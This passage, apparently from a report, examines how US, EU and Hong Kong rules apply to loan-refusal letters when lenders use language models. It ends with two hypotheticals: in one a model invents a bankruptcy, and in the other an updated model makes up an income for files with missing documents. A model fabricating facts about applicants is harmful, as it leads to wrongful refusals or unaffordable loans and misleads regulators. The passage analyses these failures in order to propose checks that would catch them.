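The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender therefore breaks this rule if its letter cites debt when late payments caused the refusal. The lender also can't leave out a main reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd.

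The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The small model in Pratama and Tseng's case got wrong whether factors helped or hurt the applicant. A letter that only names factors can't contain this error, but it gives the applicant less information.

The interpretation describes two ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, more points mean lower risk.

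| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Late payments | 10 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 |

The CFPB accepts both methods, although the debt ratio comes first under one and late payments come first under the other. SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either accepted method, so a lender that uses SHAP should check that its results are.

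When a lender combines a credit score with a banker's judgment, its reasons for refusing an applicant must come from the stage she failed. If she passes the scoring stage but a banker refuses her after reading a memo drafted by a language model, the reasons must come from what the banker reviewed. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the banker then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

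### Do the circulars on algorithms still stand?

The CFPB once had two circulars on explaining credit refusals. The 2022 circular covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular covered the use of the bureau's sample forms. The 2023 text, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, warned that vague or overly broad reasons do not comply with the law.

The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance costs. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

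The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law center. Enforcement is more likely to change. The bureau said it would cut its own enforcement to what the law requires, and pointed out that states and other federal agencies share much of this work.

Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the amendments remove references to disparate impact, the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. It is unclear whether courts will agree with this change. The amendments could make it harder to challenge a model that rejects applicants from one group more often, but they do not change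 the duty to give reasons.

### Model-risk guidance leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as checking whether a model's design is sound and its results are reliable, normally before the model is first used. For a credit score, this includes comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Monitoring then continues as products, customers and markets change. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

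These ideas would suit a language model that a bank updates by fine-tuning, but a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The footnote leaves the choice of suitable controls for them to each bank.

If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and LightGBM to score applicants, the guidance applies to LightGBM, including the quality of its inputs, but not to the language model that supplies those inputs. A fine-tuned language model that outputs only "good" or "bad" is harder to classify.

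The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also used the revision to withdraw its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. An opinion column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that the regulators had left bankers to work out many AI problems themselves.

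### The OCC's framework and its critics

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help its bank examiners assess uses of AI. The framework covers ordinary AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence", a term it adopted from a 2026 executive order.

OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Its central argument is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a model that sends refusal letters directly to applicants needs stronger controls than one that drafts notes for a banker.

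The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it can add to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that under the framework a bank may reassess a system after a material change and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Both practices are relevant to lenders. For example, an average can hide one invented bankruptcy in a thousand files.

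But the framework sets no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework neglects loan applicants. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argues that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide how AI affects fair lending. Better Markets wants applicants to be guaranteed an explanation for every refusal made with AI, and wants lending models to be independently audited.

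Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons, and the framework doesn't change banks' legal obligations. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. The objection goes too far if it means that applicants have no right to an explanation. It is more convincing as a complaint about checking, because a right to accurate reasons does little to protect applicants if nobody tests whether the reasons are accurate. An independent audit could test them.

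Better Markets also criticizes the framework for not making boards and senior managers responsible for AI risks, and for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk. Both criticisms have some basis. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions boards only when describing what a bank "may" arrange. One part of the framework says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, while another says the board may establish one.

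Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. But the OCC and another regulator, the FDIC, have told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner may therefore be less likely to criticize a bank just because it has no record of testing for hallucination.

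### The EU and Hong Kong

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to assess a person's creditworthiness or set their credit score, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The category doesn't include systems that assess companies, so a tool that only drafts memos on corporate borrowers would normally fall outside it. A tool that performs a narrow procedural task can also be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

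Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must use relevant and representative data that are as free of errors as possible. The developer must also make the system accurate enough for its purpose, test it against measures chosen in advance, and publish accuracy figures in the instructions. People must be able to oversee and override the system, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on it too much. The lender must assign oversight to competent staff, though competence may not be enough, since physicians have failed to notice when an AI system was deteriorating. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

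The Act doesn't say which accuracy measure a credit system needs. A developer could choose ROC-AUC, which wouldn't reveal a single false statement.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check the date in the current text of the Act.

In August 2024, Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, addressed generative AI in a circular on consumer protection. The circular applies to customer-facing uses in general, which would include a chatbot that explains a loan refusal. In the early stages of such a use, the Authority expects a person to keep control of decisions and make sure the model's output is accurate and not misleading. It also expects banks to let customers opt out or ask for human intervention where practicable. The circular comes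 closer to addressing hallucination than the US guidance does, but it leaves the choice of test to the bank.

### A bankruptcy that never happened

Suppose a US bank refuses a loan, and its letter to the applicant cites a bankruptcy that a language model invented. Whether the letter breaches Regulation B depends on whether the model invented the bankruptcy before or after the bank decided to refuse the loan.

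If the model invented the stated reason while writing the letter, the breach is clear. The bank had refused the applicant because of two late payments, so the letter names a factor that nobody considered and omits the real one. The bank could have caught the error by comparing the letter with the reasons from its scoring system.

The model might instead have hallucinated the bankruptcy while reading her file. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the CFPB's interpretation requires the letter to give the bankruptcy as a reason, as this letter does. Someone comparing the letter with the scoring system's reasons would find no mismatch, and SHAP could correctly show that the bankruptcy drove the decision.

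Whether this letter is accurate in the legal sense is debatable. The bank did consider a bankruptcy, but the interpretation refers to negative factors "in the applicant's record", and her record contains none. EU data protection law addresses the error more directly by requiring personal data to be accurate.

| Test | Invented while writing the letter | Invented while reading the file |
|---|---|---|
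| Compare the letter with the scoring system's reasons | Finds the error | Misses it |
| Compare each stated fact with the source documents | Finds the error | Finds the error |

The second test would not catch a fact that is true but played no part in the decision, so a lender needs both tests. Regulation B requires neither, because it governs the reasons a lender gives, not how the lender checks them.

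The duty to be specific at least helps the applicant discover the error. If the bank cites a bankruptcy she never had, she can complain, whereas "credit history" might not have made her suspicious. But another US law requires the bank to tell her if it relied on a credit report, and she may then waste time disputing a report that is correct.

### An update that stops refusing incomplete files

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and 400 of them lack a document it needs for a decision. It fine-tunes its language model on past loans, and the new version ranks borrowers better but rarely stops when a document is missing.

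| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC for default | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Incomplete files the model stops | 380 | 120 |
| Incomplete files that go through | 20 | 280 |

When a file lacks the data needed for a decision, Regulation B lets a lender refuse the application as incomplete or send the applicant a notice asking for the missing data. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that if the applicant doesn't respond in time, the lender has met its obligations for that notice. Instead of taking either step, the new version makes up an income.

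If the lender then refuses someone because of that income, the stated reason has the same flaw as the bankruptcy found in the file. If it approves the loan, it sends no refusal letter, so the rule on reasons doesn't help a borrower who can't afford the payments. For a home loan, the lender would probably breach the Truth in Lending Act, which separately requires it to verify income from documents. For other loans, a supervisor might treat repeated failures as an unsafe practice, but no rule described above requires the model itself to abstain.

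The lender could have found the problem by giving both versions the same incomplete files before release and counting how often each one stopped. The test should include complete files too, because a model that stops too often can also cause a breach. If an application contains enough data for a decision, Regulation B doesn't allow the lender to give incompleteness as the reason for refusing it.

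The new version would do better in a comparison of predicted and actual defaults, which the model-risk guidance recommends for the models it covers. The OCC suggests reassessing a system after a material change, which might lead the bank to run the right test, but only if it considers the update material and thinks to check abstention. The AI Act requires a new compliance assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Even then, the lender could miss the loss if it chooses to measure only the accuracy of default predictions.
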